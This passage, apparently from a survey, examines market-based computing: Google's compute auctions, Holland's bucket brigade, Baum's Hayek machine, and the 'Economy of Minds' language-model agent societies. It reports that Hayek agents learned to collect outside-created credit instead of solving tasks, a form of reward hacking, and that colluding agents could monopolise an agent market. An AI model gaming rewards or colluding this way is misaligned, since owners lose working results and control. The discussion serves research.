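- The video team could use either cluster and would pay 500.

At the reserve prices, the email and maps teams both request A, while the video team takes the cheaper B. Demand in A is twice the supply, so the auction raises A's price to 5. The maps team drops out rather than pay 500, and the auction ends. The email team pays 500 and the video team 200. Before the next auction, the maps team can raise its limit or rewrite its software to run in B.

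Stokely and colleagues rejected the general form of Vickrey's auction because it takes too much computation with many goods and does not produce one clear price per unit. Their clock auction took a few minutes for about 100 bidders and 100 resources. It finds prices at which supply covers demand, but not necessarily the most valuable allocation. If some teams want to buy and sell at once, it might never finish, although Stokely and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice.

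Google ran six auctions over several months. Prices rose in crowded clusters, most bids were for capacity in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Several large teams sold their quotas in the most expensive clusters and moved. Other teams paid large premiums to keep growing where they were, because moving would have taken too much engineering work. A central planner would have had trouble telling these two groups apart, since the teams knew best how hard their own software was to move. In this case, the evidence supports Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge.

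The effect of the bidding itself is harder to judge, because the reserve prices already made crowded clusters expensive, and a posted price list based on the same formula might have led some of the same teams to move. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in overall utilisation, but they measured prices and trades and did not compare the clusters' use before and after the auctions.

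The bids also became less informative. In three successive auctions, the median gap between a winning team's limit and the price it paid was 0.92 per cent, then 0.25, then 0.09. Stokely and colleagues take this as a sign that teams had become familiar with market prices. But the bidding page displayed provisional prices, and a team that bids roughly the displayed price reveals little about how much it values the capacity. The email team's limit of 700 showed that it would accept a much higher price, which a limit of 501 would not have shown.

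Some teams learned to profit from one auction to the next, and had more chances to do so as price differences between resources grew. Such trading can move capacity to teams that need it more, but it can also lead teams to hold capacity they do not need while they wait for a better price. Google responded by redesigning its budgeting to encourage thrift and discourage teams from hoarding capacity or overestimating their needs. Spawn had not faced this problem because its programs followed fixed strategies that the experimenters had written.

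### Why so few of these markets lasted

In 2005 Lai found it surprising that, after 17 years of research, there was no commercial or free system for allocating computing by market. Shneidman and colleagues observed the same year that such projects reappeared every few years without catching on. The explanations given then apply to today's data centres only to the extent that the same obstacles remain.

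Volatile prices are an obstacle, but probably not the main one. Lai suggested auctioning fixed shares of a processor for a set period, so that a web server could count on its capacity, though some reserved capacity would sit idle. Google's auctions sold long-term quotas, which also protected teams from price changes between auctions.

Bidding is hard for people. Shneidman and colleagues point out that a buyer has to predict, minutes or days ahead, what a job will need. A bid for too little capacity is useless even if it wins, and a bid for too much is likely to lose to one that asks for less. Few researchers could say what four hours of processor time are worth to them a week before a conference deadline. Google reduced the effort by letting teams enter their needs in familiar terms, which it translated into processors, memory and disk. Software modules could bid for themselves, as Spawn's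 did, but they would still need good estimates of their needs.

Budgets are a more serious problem, because someone has to allocate them. Administrators set the funding rates in Spawn, and Google distributed the budget dollars. Managers can give one team twice as much money as another, just as they could with quotas, and teams can still lobby for more. The market adds only the freedom to choose when and where to spend, which is worth most when needs change from week to week or when some teams can move more easily than others. Shneidman and colleagues warn that with artificial money, heavy users run out, hoarders take money out of circulation, and newcomers' starting credits cause inflation. They suggest using real money, but expect researchers to dislike losing machines to richer colleagues.

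Central schedulers are often good enough. Shneidman and colleagues explain that existing schedulers aimed to keep machines busy, which works well until demand exceeds supply and somebody has to decide whose job waits. In Lai's simulation, too, the market made a difference only under heavy load. A market also has to measure what it sells. Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1999), in *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, thought it impractical to charge programs for every instruction and wasteful to charge them all a flat fee, and recommended something in between. Google's market avoided most of this overhead by selling only large, long-term quotas, while ordinary schedulers still decided which job ran on which machine from moment to moment.

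## The Hayek machine and its language-model successor

Spawn and Google's auctions allocated machines among bidders but did nothing to improve the bidders' work. A market can also be a method of learning. The owner starts with modules that do the job badly, pays for good results, and lets the payments between modules determine which survive and multiply.

Such a market has to work out how much each step or module contributed to a result, a problem called credit assignment. A chess player who wins after forty moves gets a single reward at the end, which does not show which moves earned it. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) studied the same problem in systems of rules, where a long sequence of rules may act before any reward comes.

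### Holland's bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland suggested that rules could assign credit by paying each other. He wrote about the idea in "Properties of the bucket brigade", a paper in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms* (1985). His classifier systems consist of many small rules, or classifiers. Each has a condition, an action and a number called its strength, which serves as its money. The rules communicate through a shared list of messages. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe one cycle as follows:

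1. The system compares every message on the list with every rule's condition.
2. Each rule that matches a message makes a bid based on its strength.
3. The highest bidders post new messages for the next cycle. Some messages make the system act, for instance by moving a robot one step.
4. Those bidders pay their bids to the rules that were active in the previous cycle and set up the conditions for them.
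5. If an action turns out to be useful, an outside critic adds strength to the rules active at that moment.

Holland's payment rule is called a bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass water from hand to hand towards a fire. Credit passes from the rules that collect the reward back to the earlier rules that made the reward possible. New rules with some starting money replace those that go bankrupt.

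A rule's bid becomes an estimate of what it earns. Suppose a rule bids a tenth of its strength and receives 5 credits each time it acts. At a strength of 80 it pays 8 credits and loses 3, and at a strength of 20 it pays 2 and gains 3. It breaks even only at 50, where it bids the 5 credits it will receive. Those 5 credits go to the rule that acted before it.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, report that classifier systems rarely kept a stable chain of more than a few rules. They attribute this to many rules being active at once, which makes it unclear which rule should get the reward. Kwee and colleagues add that Holland's system did not conserve credit, so it could create money and cause inflation.

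A rule's bid also affected both its priority and its solvency. A programmer who writes rules by hand gives the important ones high bids. But a rule stays solvent only if the rules that follow it bid more on average than it does. If a rule for stopping at an obstacle bids 9 and the rule that usually acts next bids 3, the stopping rule loses 6 credits each time and soon goes bankrupt, however useful it is. Many sets of rules that would work if somebody fixed them in place therefore cannot survive in the market.

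Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of Kwee's two co-authors, had designed systems in 1987 that did conserve credit, apart from consumption and outside rewards, but their agents could take money from each other and use it for a while without contributing anything.

### Baum's Hayek machine

Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, proposed a learning system called the Hayek machine. Its modules, which Eric Baum called agents, are small programs with some wealth of their own. He and Igor Durdanovic developed several versions at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, changing mainly the language of the agents' programs. In the version they tested most fully, Hayek3, the whole problem is a single piece of property. The agent that owns it can act on it, collect any reward and sell it on, and no other agent can touch it in the meantime. Each step is an auction:

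1. Every agent simulates its own program on the current state of the problem and estimates the value of the state it would reach. It bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and takes over. In the first auction there is no previous owner, and the payment leaves the system.
3. The new owner carries out its actions, which may be dozens of moves long, and collects any reward.

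An owner that estimates it can do better than the other bidders can keep the problem by outbidding them, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

Suppose the software-writing system gains a reader module, which finds the faulty line for the search module. The test module delivers the finished fix to a user who pays 10 credits. The reader, search and test modules bid 2, 5 and 8 credits.

| Module | Pays | Receives | Gain |
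|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 2 | 5 from the search module | 3 |
| Search | 5 | 8 from the test module | 3 |
| Test | 8 | 10 from the user | 2 |

The user pays only the test module, but all three modules profit. Their gains add up to 8 credits, which is the reward minus the 2 credits that left the system at the start.

The chain grows backwards from the reward. At first, only the module that delivers a working fix earns anything. Because that step pays well, rival test modules bid more for a drafted fix, which makes drafting profitable. Rival search modules then bid more for a located fault, which makes reading profitable. The price of each state so comes to estimate the reward it leads to.

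Baum and Durdanovic recorded a chain of four agents solving a puzzle in Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid until one of them can drive out. The agents won five auctions with bids of 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. The last agent won the final two auctions. It had slightly overestimated the reward and lost 0.7 credits on this puzzle, although it was making money on others.

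Wealth determines which agents reproduce and which go bankrupt. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself and pays the copy's starting sum out of its own wealth. In return, it gets a tenth of the copy's profits plus a small fixed amount. An agent whose wealth falls below its starting sum leaves the system, and its remaining money goes back to its creator, which therefore loses only part of its investment.

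Agents also pay a tax on every instruction they execute, a millionth of a credit in the best runs, so the market favours programs that use less computation.

A run starts with one hand-written agent, which only creates agents from random code. New agents start with no money until one of them happens to earn a reward. After that, each new agent starts with a sum equal to the largest reward, so that it can afford any sensible bid.

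### How agents profit by doing harm

Baum and Durdanovic attribute the machine's stability to three conditions, which they take partly from Miller and Drexler. The conditions are that everything is owned by some agent, agents trade only voluntarily, and payments between agents conserve credit. If the agents also accept only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world.

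In the chain of three modules, the test module bids 8 credits for a drafted fix that is worth 10 to it. A rival that does the same work could bid 9 and gain 1 credit without adding anything. Once competition has raised the bid to nearly 10, that opportunity is gone. A newcomer then has to pay the search module at least as much as the old test module did, so it can profit only by earning more than 10 credits from the user or by using less computation, which is taxed.

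Baum had made the general argument in a 1998 paper, whose abstract appears in the Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007). The abstract compares his result to the first welfare theorem of economics, which gives conditions for a competitive market to leave no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The argument assumes rational agents, but Hayek's agents begin as random code. Baum and Durdanovic expected irrational agents to lose their money to the others until mostly rational ones remained. Later work on sequential auctions proved a more exact result about when selfish bidding produces the best joint behaviour.

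Without the three conditions, agents can profit at the system's expense. For example, three rules might finish a job together and share a reward of 12. If a fourth rule becomes active just as the reward comes in and spoils part of the work, the reward falls to 10 and each rule gets 2.50. The fourth rule gains 2.50 while the other three lose a total of 4.50, and the market will then produce more rules like the fourth. Baum and Durdanovic see this as the central flaw in Holland's classifier systems. They say EURISKO, in which one heuristic claimed credit for the others' discoveries, had the same weakness.

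They tested the diagnosis by breaking the conditions on purpose:

- When credit could appear from outside, for example because new agents received money that no other agent had paid, the system soon learned to collect that money and stopped solving problems. Programming errors had the same effect more than once.
- When credit leaked out too fast, through a tax above a hundred-thousandth of a credit per instruction, the economy collapsed into more or less random agents.
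- When the system chose each auction's winner at random, with chances in proportion to the bids, it never solved a Blocks World problem with more than six blocks. Researchers on classifier systems had recommended this rule. It violates property rights because an owner may have to sell to a low bidder.

The experiments with outside money are the best evidence for the diagnosis, because the agents found the exploit it predicts. The experiment with random winners is harder to interpret. If the best bidder wins only 80 per cent of the time, the best bidders win every step of a ten-step chain in about 11 per cent of attempts. Random choice could therefore ruin long chains by letting the wrong agents act, whatever its effect on their incentives.

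### Two hundred blocks

Baum and Durdanovic's version of Blocks World, an old test problem in AI, has four stacks of coloured blocks. The machine has to copy the colours of the first stack onto the second, moving one block at a time and using the other two stacks as working space. It must then declare that it has finished, and it gets a reward equal to the height of the stack if the copy is right and nothing otherwise. Solving a tall stack can take thousands of moves, and no reward comes before the end.

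The earliest version of the Hayek machine handled large problems only if it received extra rewards for partial progress. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that, given such rewards and some simple features of the problem, it learned to solve Blocks World problems of any size.

Hayek3 did without the extra rewards. Its best run solved almost 90 per cent of problems with 200-block stacks in three colours, after about a week of learning on a 450 MHz Pentium computer. The population had grown to 1,000 agents or more, which had specialised:

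- A few cleaners removed wrong blocks from the second stack.
- About a thousand stackers each knew a different way of digging out blocks and adding them to the copy. The one that would add the most correct blocks usually won the auction.
- Closers declared the job finished.

Hundreds of agents acted in turn on a single problem. Nobody had programmed this division of work, and the agents' choices depended on how the blocks were arranged in each problem.

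Baum and Durdanovic helped the machine by giving its programming language a function, NumCorrect, that counts how many blocks of the copy are already right. The agents' bids were roughly proportional to this number, so the function gave them much of the information they needed to value a state. Without it, the machine solved stacks of about 50 blocks. When the researchers added an instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code, which made useful mutations easier to reach, the machine discovered the exact counting function on its own. But its version ran slowly, and after a week the machine reliably solved only 20-block problems.

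Baum and Durdanovic also ran other learning methods for comparison. A neural network trained to evaluate positions handled eight blocks with NumCorrect and four without it. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs instead of paying their parts, did little better than four. The market's advantage was therefore large with or without NumCorrect, at least over the methods of the time as Baum and Durdanovic tuned them.

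The machine did less well on other puzzles. Over several runs, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles sold with Rush Hour, and its best run could solve nine at once, while genetic programming solved none. On Rubik's cube, one version solved 80 per cent of cubes scrambled by 20 random quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those scrambled by 30. Another, starting from thoroughly scrambled cubes, got about ten of the small pieces into place. Every version then stopped improving. Each further step needs a longer sequence of moves that doesn't undo earlier work. Mutation was unlikely to find such a sequence, and a market can reward a useful agent only after something has produced it.

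Baum and Durdanovic tried to address this by letting some agents specialise in creating others, with royalties going to the owners of any code they reused. After a week, these creators had made the system 30 to 50 per cent better than a control in which random mutations replaced their designs. But their pattern-matching used so much computation that the system did no better overall than the simpler version.

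### Trying to reproduce it

Baum and Durdanovic presented the last version, Hayek4, in *An Artificial Economy of Post Production Systems* (2000). Hayek4's agents are rules that match and rewrite strings of symbols, a form general enough to express any computation. They reported that Hayek4 had found five rules that together solve Blocks World problems of any size.

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4 and found it hard to reproduce. They had to tune several settings, and wrote that making the system stable "still seems to remain an art". When they put in the five known rules by hand, the system copied stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts and 30 blocks within 1,000. Allowing the rules to have offspring, even without mutations, made progress much slower. Each new agent entered with a bid slightly above the highest existing one, so it always won its first auctions, which probably disrupted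 a chain that already worked. When the system had to find the rules by itself, it typically got no further than stacks of five blocks.

Kwee and colleagues had changed the design, so this is not a clean failure to replicate. They gave each agent one rule instead of several, paid a fixed reward of 100 regardless of problem size, and adjusted bids by a standard method from other learning systems. Still, the results suggest that the three conditions are not enough to make such a market learn reliably. The settings and the disruption caused by new agents also matter a great deal.

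The rebuilt system did succeed at a small task that required memory. It had to reach food in a maze, starting from either end, and two places in the maze looked identical although the right move was east in one and west in the other. Kwee and colleagues added one bit of memory that agents could set. After about 1,000 attempts, the system learned to set the bit on the way in and read it at those two places. The population, which had grown to 1,000 or more, shrank to eight agents, each of which bid 100, the full reward. Competition had eliminated the profit from every step, as expected from Baum's argument for a task that the system can complete every time.

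### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, apply Baum's scheme to language models. Each agent is the same model with different instructions, and the model's parameters never change. An agent has a trigger prompt, which describes when it should act, an action prompt, which describes what it should do, a fixed bid and some wealth. A step works as follows:

1. Every agent reads the current state of the task, and its trigger prompt leads the model to answer yes or no to the question of whether it should act.
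2. Among the agents that answered yes, the one with the highest bid wins.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the house if it is the first, and carries out its action.
4. The last agent to act collects any reward for the finished task.

Agents occasionally pay rent between tasks, and those that run out of money leave the population. New agents come from two processes, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation and exploration. In exploitation, a model makes a small change to the richest agent's prompt. In exploration, it amends the prompt of a bankrupt or poor agent to correct whatever went wrong.

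A new agent bids slightly more than the highest rival bid in the first auction it is eligible for, so it wins that auction and gets a trial. Its bid never changes afterwards. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model write the bids, giving every agent the same bid, and setting bids in proportion to wealth as Holland did, but the fixed individual bids worked best. They connect this result with Baum's finding that adjustable bids can inflate into speculative bubbles.

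They also prove that, in the long run, the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up just below the value of acting there. Suppose that value is 8, the highest bid is 6 and newcomers add at most 0.1. A newcomer at 6.1 makes a profit and survives, a later one at 6.2 does too, and the bid rises until no profit is left. An agent that bids more than 8 loses money and goes bankrupt. But the bid needs about twenty successful newcomers to get close to 8. The societies that Qi and colleagues trained had 10 to 17 agents, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute. They learned from between 30 and 100 tasks, so their bids may have been far from the values that the theorem describes.

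A fixed bid also makes the auction much simpler than Baum's. A Hayek agent bids more when it is close to a solution, while an agent in Economy of Minds bids the same amount whenever it bids. The auction is in effect a ranked list, and the highest-ranked agent whose trigger fires acts next. In the paper, only whether the trigger fires depends on the situation, although John's article describes agents as estimating how well suited they are and bidding accordingly. After training, Qi and colleagues switch off payments, rent and births and keep the prompts and the ranking, so the market is used only to build the society.

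The system also departs from credit conservation in a way Baum had warned about. In Hayek, a parent pays its child's starting sum, but the training procedure for Economy of Minds gives new agents starting wealth without charging anyone. An agent could in principle live for a while on newcomers' bids without contributing to any solution. This is limited because when an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system removes it, restores everyone else's wealth to its earlier level and repeats the task. Newcomers that lose their money slowly over several tasks still enrich the agents they pay, although rent works against this by draining credits. Qi and colleagues do not report that any agent exploited the free starting wealth.

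### Five kinds of task

Qi and colleagues tested the system on school competition mathematics, financial research, open-ended scientific questions, computing hardware design, and a program for copying data between cloud providers. In most cases, they compared a society of deliberately limited agents with a single agent that could use every tool and action.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
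|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B model | 15.9% correct before training, 57.0% after | Single agent 51.9% |
| MATH, Gemma 2 9B model | 4.2% before, 45.1% after | Single agent 44.3% |
| Financial research | 45.0% before, 60.0% after | Single agent 45.0%; debating agents 50.0% |
| Scientific research | Best 20.0%, mean 8.5% | Self-improving agents: best 5.0%, mean 1.8% |
| Hardware design (energy use × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | Single agent 43.1; specialised search program 80.2 |
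| Cloud data transfer (cost, lower is better) | Best 657, mean 673 | OpenEvolve, a program that evolves code, 930 |

The mathematics result needs the most care. The agents were planners, executors and verifiers, each limited to answers of 64 to 256 tokens, so none could write out a long solution alone. Training on 100 problems raised the Llama society's score by more than 40 points. But a second table in the paper, which compares economic settings, lists 57.0 per cent as the best run and 43.9 per cent as the mean for the same settings. That mean is eight points below the single agent's 51.9 per cent. The Kempner article repeats the comparison of 57 with 51.9 and does not mention the mean.

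The mean may understate the finished society's performance. For the scientific questions, Qi and colleagues averaged over checkpoints saved during training, which include half-trained societies, and they may have done the same for mathematics. The best score overstates performance, because it is the highest of several results on the test itself. The single agent's 51.9 per cent is an officially published figure for the model, and Qi and colleagues did not run that comparison themselves.

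The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so one more right answer adds five percentage points. The financial society's rise from 45 to 60 per cent is a rise from 9 right answers to 12, and its lead over the debating agents is two questions. On the science test, the best result of 20 per cent is four right answers, compared with one, and the averages are fewer than two right answers, compared with fewer than one.

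The hardware task was to find efficient ways of running 24 parts of an image-recognition network on a chip. Economy of Minds scored about half as much as DOSA, a specialised search program, and lower scores are better. A single agent using the same language model achieved about nine tenths of that improvement, and Economy of Minds scored 9 per cent lower than the single agent.

On the cloud task, the starting program cost about 1,035. The society reached 673 on average over three attempts and 657 at best, while a baseline that took the best of many multi-agent runs without evolution reached only 999. Part of the society's gain may not come from the market, because each attempt in its training continued from the last working program. The baseline lacked that advantage if its runs started afresh. OpenEvolve had 300 iterations and the society only 30 episodes, but these counts are not comparable,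 since an episode could contain more than 20 steps.

None of these comparisons gave both sides the same amount of computation. Before every step, each agent calls the model to decide whether to act. On one scientific problem, a society of 12 agents took ten steps, so it may have needed up to 120 of these calls as well as the ten actions. John reports that the researchers plan to compare societies against a stronger model and against a single model that computes for longer, giving each the same amount of computation. Until then, their results don't show that a society uses computation better than one agent.

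### Selection and bidding

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy one at a time, on the financial task.

| Version | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The full system's best score here is 65.0 per cent, while the paper's text and main comparison give 60.0 per cent for the trained society. The ranking of the versions matters more than the exact scores. Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, or less than one question out of 20. Removing exploration halved it, to well below the 45 per cent that the society scored before any training. Most of the benefit therefore came from replacing and rewriting agents, and relatively little from using bids to choose which agent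 acts.

The payments still matter because they determine each agent's wealth, which determines which agents the system copies and which it replaces. But the experiments do not compare the market with the simpler alternative of ranking agents by some other measure of their contribution and rewriting the worst ones.

On mathematics, Qi and colleagues kept every part of the economy and changed the size of the rent and rewards. The mean score fell from 43.9 per cent to 41.8 with ten times the rent, to 39.0 with rewards a fifth of the original size, and to 40.9 with rewards four times as large. These drops in the mean are modest, and the economy seems less fragile than Hayek4, although the best score fell by at least ten points each time.

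The rewriting produced sensible instructions. In the run on scientific questions, nine of the eleven successful training tasks depended on the descendants of one executor agent. Its prompt began with four general instructions, such as to keep track of signs and units. After five generations it had eight, including to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns before starting and to substitute the answer back into the original equations. This family of agents acquired these habits on physics and chemistry tasks and later used them on biology. In the cloud task, the agent that called for expensive evaluations acquired instructions to run cheap checks first.

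Qi and colleagues argue that the society's way of working changed as a result. An early success took ten steps, including three checks by verifiers, while a later one took three, because by then the executor checked its own work. But their list of successful tasks shows no steady trend. The first five took five steps on average and the last five took 4.8, and one of the late ones took ten. Some of the structure also came from the designers, who chose the starting roles, restricted which agents could finish a task, and, on the scientific tasks, stopped two agents with the same role from acting in succession.

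### A generalist among specialists

One capable agent might take over such a market. Qi and colleagues tested this on the financial task, where each ordinary agent had only one tool, such as web search or a search of company filings. They added an agent with all the tools. This generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while the filing and web specialists grew to between five and eight agents each.

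They attribute the result to how the prompts evolved. The filing specialist's prompt became more exact about a few recurring mistakes, such as confusing a company's total with the figure for one division. The generalist's prompt collected broad warnings about breaking down questions, checking sources and keeping accounting definitions consistent, which made it more careful everywhere but not especially good at any one step, so specialists often outbid it. This fits how bids work, since a specialist's offspring keep a narrow trigger and pay only for situations that suit them.

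The generalist used the same underlying model as the specialists, so its only advantage was access to more tools. On this task that advantage was small, since a single agent with every tool scored 45 per cent, the same as the untrained society. The experiment did not test what would happen if one agent ran on a much stronger model. Qi and colleagues' theory does not rule out a takeover either. It shows that agents that bid more than they are worth eventually go bankrupt, but a group that colludes can survive, and even form a monopoly, as long as it does not lose money in its dealings with others.

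## Sequential auctions: when each bidder's profit serves the common goal

Baum's argument assumed rational agents, and the agents in Economy of Minds cannot change their bids, so neither shows what happens when every module chooses its bids for its own profit. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues gave the strongest formal answer in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They proved that modules which buy a task, work on it and sell it on can together complete it in the best overall way, even though each pursues only its own profit. To their knowledge, nobody had proved this for the earlier schemes, from Holland's bucket brigade to the Hayek machine.

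### Buying a task and selling it on

As in the Hayek machine, the winner of each auction changes the state of the whole task, in the one way it can, and resells it. But the auction is now a second-price one, so the winner pays the highest rival bid. Its profit on the step is

profit = r + γB − P,

where r is the reward that the step itself earns, less any cost of carrying it out, B is the highest bid for the state that the module leaves behind, and P is the highest rival bid for the state it bought. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later income count for less. Losing bidders pay and receive nothing.

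Suppose a user of the software-writing system pays 10 credits for a tested fix, drafting costs 5 credits of processor time and testing costs 2. Without discounting, a drafted fix is worth 8 credits to the test module. If the draft sells for 8, a located fault is worth 3 to the search module, which would draft the fix. A new patch module can instead send the user a stock repair, which costs 1 credit and earns 3 on average, so the fault is worth 2 to it. These values equal the whole system's gain from each option. If both modules bid what the fault is worth to them, the search module wins and the system takes the more profitable option.

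In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, the figures 3 and 2 are known as Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward that follows if the system takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. If every module bids its Q-value, the highest bidder is always the right module to act. The proof that selfish modules will bid this way starts from the end of the task:

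1. At the last step there is nothing to resell, so the state is worth exactly the reward that the module would earn. Under the second-price rule, it does best by bidding that amount.
2. One step earlier, the next state will sell for the highest of those honest bids. The present state is therefore worth the module's own reward plus that price, which is its Q-value, and honest bidding is again best.
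3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, back to the start.

Honest bidding is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no module can gain by changing only its own bids. If the task has a fixed maximum length, honest bidding is also the only equilibrium left after the modules repeatedly discard any bidding rule for which another rule always does at least as well and sometimes better. For tasks without such a limit, Chang and colleagues prove only that honest bidding is one equilibrium, and there may be others.

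### Why the theorem uses copies

Under the profit formula, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If the test module bids 8 for a drafted fix and a less efficient rival bids 6, the search module receives 8 credits, the test module pays 6, and someone outside the market has to supply the other 2. Baum and Durdanovic had found that agents soon learn to collect money from outside the market. The test module could even bid 50 and still pay 6, and the search module would then receive 50 credits for a draft worth 8. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

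Their remedy is to give the system at least two copies of every module. Copies value each state equally, so in the honest equilibrium the two highest bids are the same and the buyer pays what the seller receives. The price of each state is then its optimal value, the most the system can still earn from there. In the example, a drafted fix sells for 8 and a located fault for 3.

Copies also discourage a module from winning by bidding far more than a state is worth to it. Suppose two modules value a state at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The first wins and pays only the other's bid of 0. The second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2 to it. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the module that values the state less keeps winning. A copy of the winner would bid against it and at least make it pay something for the state.

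Chang and colleagues tested the scheme on a row of six positions, with one module that stepped left and another that stepped right. The system started at the left end and earned 0.8 if it reached the right end within 20 steps. The modules learned their bids through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method that makes a network more likely to repeat choices that earned more reward than usual. Without copies, the system did not find the best policy under any of the payment rules they tried. With copies, it learned fastest under the credit-conserving Vickrey auction, in which the buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives that same amount. Paying the seller the highest bid still produced bubbles, in which the module for stepping left outbid the one for stepping right. The modules drew their bids at random from a learned range, so even two copies seldom bid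 the same amount.

Another small test shows what goes wrong without copies, even if credit is conserved. The system could alternate between positions A and B and earn 0.5 on each move, or stay at B and earn 0.3 each time. Only one module had any use for A, so the second-highest bid there was 0, and the module that moved the system from B to A received nothing when it sold A. B was therefore worth only 0.5 to that module. The module that kept the system at B could sell B again for 0.5, so B was worth 0.8 to it, and it kept winning the auction. With copies, two modules bid for A, which gave A a proper price, and the system learned a better policy.

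The society also adapted well to new goals. In one test, the modules had to open a door and reach a green square, and the reward then moved to a blue square. The society relearned the task significantly faster than a single network that chose among the same skills, and fewer of its parameters changed. In a follow-up, *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested a minimal case in which only the last of three actions had to change. The society adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as a single network trained by PPO. They attribute this to each module learning from its own transactions, so that a mistake at one step does not disturb what the others have learned. Their proof covers only decision sequences without cycles. An owner who often changes one part of a job may find this adaptability more useful than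 the optimality theorem.

### Foresight and rewards

The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct, since the modules, like the objects in an agoric system, will serve whatever the owner pays for. Each module must also seek only credits, because one that valued drafting for its own sake would bid too much for a located fault.

The modules must also be short-sighted, so that each considers only the profit on one purchase and one resale and ignores how its bid might affect later auctions. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2011), in *Sequential Auctions and Externalities*, show what can happen when bidders look further ahead. Suppose two items are sold in sequence. Module A values each at 5, and module B wants only one, which it values at 4. If A wins the first item, B will compete for the second and A will have to pay 4 for it. If B wins the first item, B drops out and A gets the second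 for nothing. Not counting the price of the first item, A expects to gain 6 if it wins that item and 5 if it loses, so it will pay at most 1 for it. B outbids A, and the items produce a total value of 9 instead of 10.

The losses can be much larger. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that a series of second-price auctions can be arbitrarily inefficient with such bidders, even when the value of a bundle is the sum of its parts. A series of first-price auctions always achieves at least half of the best total value if every bidder wants only one item. But *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (2013) shows that when some bidders want one item and others want as many as they can get, the inefficiency of first-price auctions can grow in proportion to the number of items or bidders, whichever is smaller. These results are about selling several separate items to bidders who know each other's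 values, so they do not contradict the theorem about reselling a single task. They do mean that the honest bidding in that theorem may break down once modules learn to plan across auctions.

### Copies that earn nothing and buyers without rivals

In October 2026, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such a market works without copies. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, they object that the copies in the theorem would have no reason to take part. When two identical test modules bid 8 for a drafted fix, the winner pays 8, spends 2 on testing and receives 10, so its profit is zero. A module that stays out also earns zero, and it avoids the risk of taking part. Nobody would want to copy their own module either, because the copy would compete away their profit.

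This objection is strongest in an open market, where separate companies decide whether to offer their modules. The owner of a closed system can copy modules freely without persuading anyone to offer them. But if the owner charges rent and removes modules that run out of credits, as Economy of Minds does, copies that make no profit would eventually disappear there too.

The opposite extreme is a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Gemp and colleagues simulated a network of translators, each of which could translate one language into another at a fixed cost. A correct translation into the target language earned $1. Translating French directly into English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02, so the market had to find the cheaper route.

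With one translator for each pair of languages, a text in Spanish had only one possible buyer. Under the second-price rule, that buyer paid nothing but the seller was owed the buyer's full bid, so the platform had to add $0.88. Under the credit-conserving rule, the buyer paid nothing, so the seller received nothing. The first-price rule had nearly the same result because the buyer learned to bid almost nothing. The French-to-Spanish translator then could not cover its costs and went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy removed a buyer from an earlier auction and left another lone buyer, until no route through the network worked.

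The same comparison applies to a drafted fix worth 8 credits to the best test module. The table assumes that first-price bidders know what their rivals would pay.

| Payment rule | Seller receives if there is no rival | If a rival values the draft at 6 | If there is an exact copy | Subsidy in the three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8, 2 and 0 |
| Credit-conserving | 0 | 6 | 8 | None |
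| First-price | Almost 0 | About 6 | 8 | None |

If the search module receives nothing for a draft that cost it 5 credits, it stops drafting. If it receives 6, it can continue, but a located fault is worth only 6 − 5 = 1 credit to it. The patch module therefore wins with a bid of 2, and the system gains 2 credits instead of 3. A rival to the test module prevents the collapse but does not guarantee that the best module wins.

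In the translation network, modest competition removed the need for a subsidy. Gemp and colleagues put several translators on each route, with costs up to 50% above or below a common figure. Prices rose, the earlier translators made a profit, and the market found the cheapest route. With two translators on each route, two of the four methods for learning to bid failed, because one lost about half of the auctions it could have won and the other stopped experimenting too soon. With four translators on each route, all the methods succeeded.

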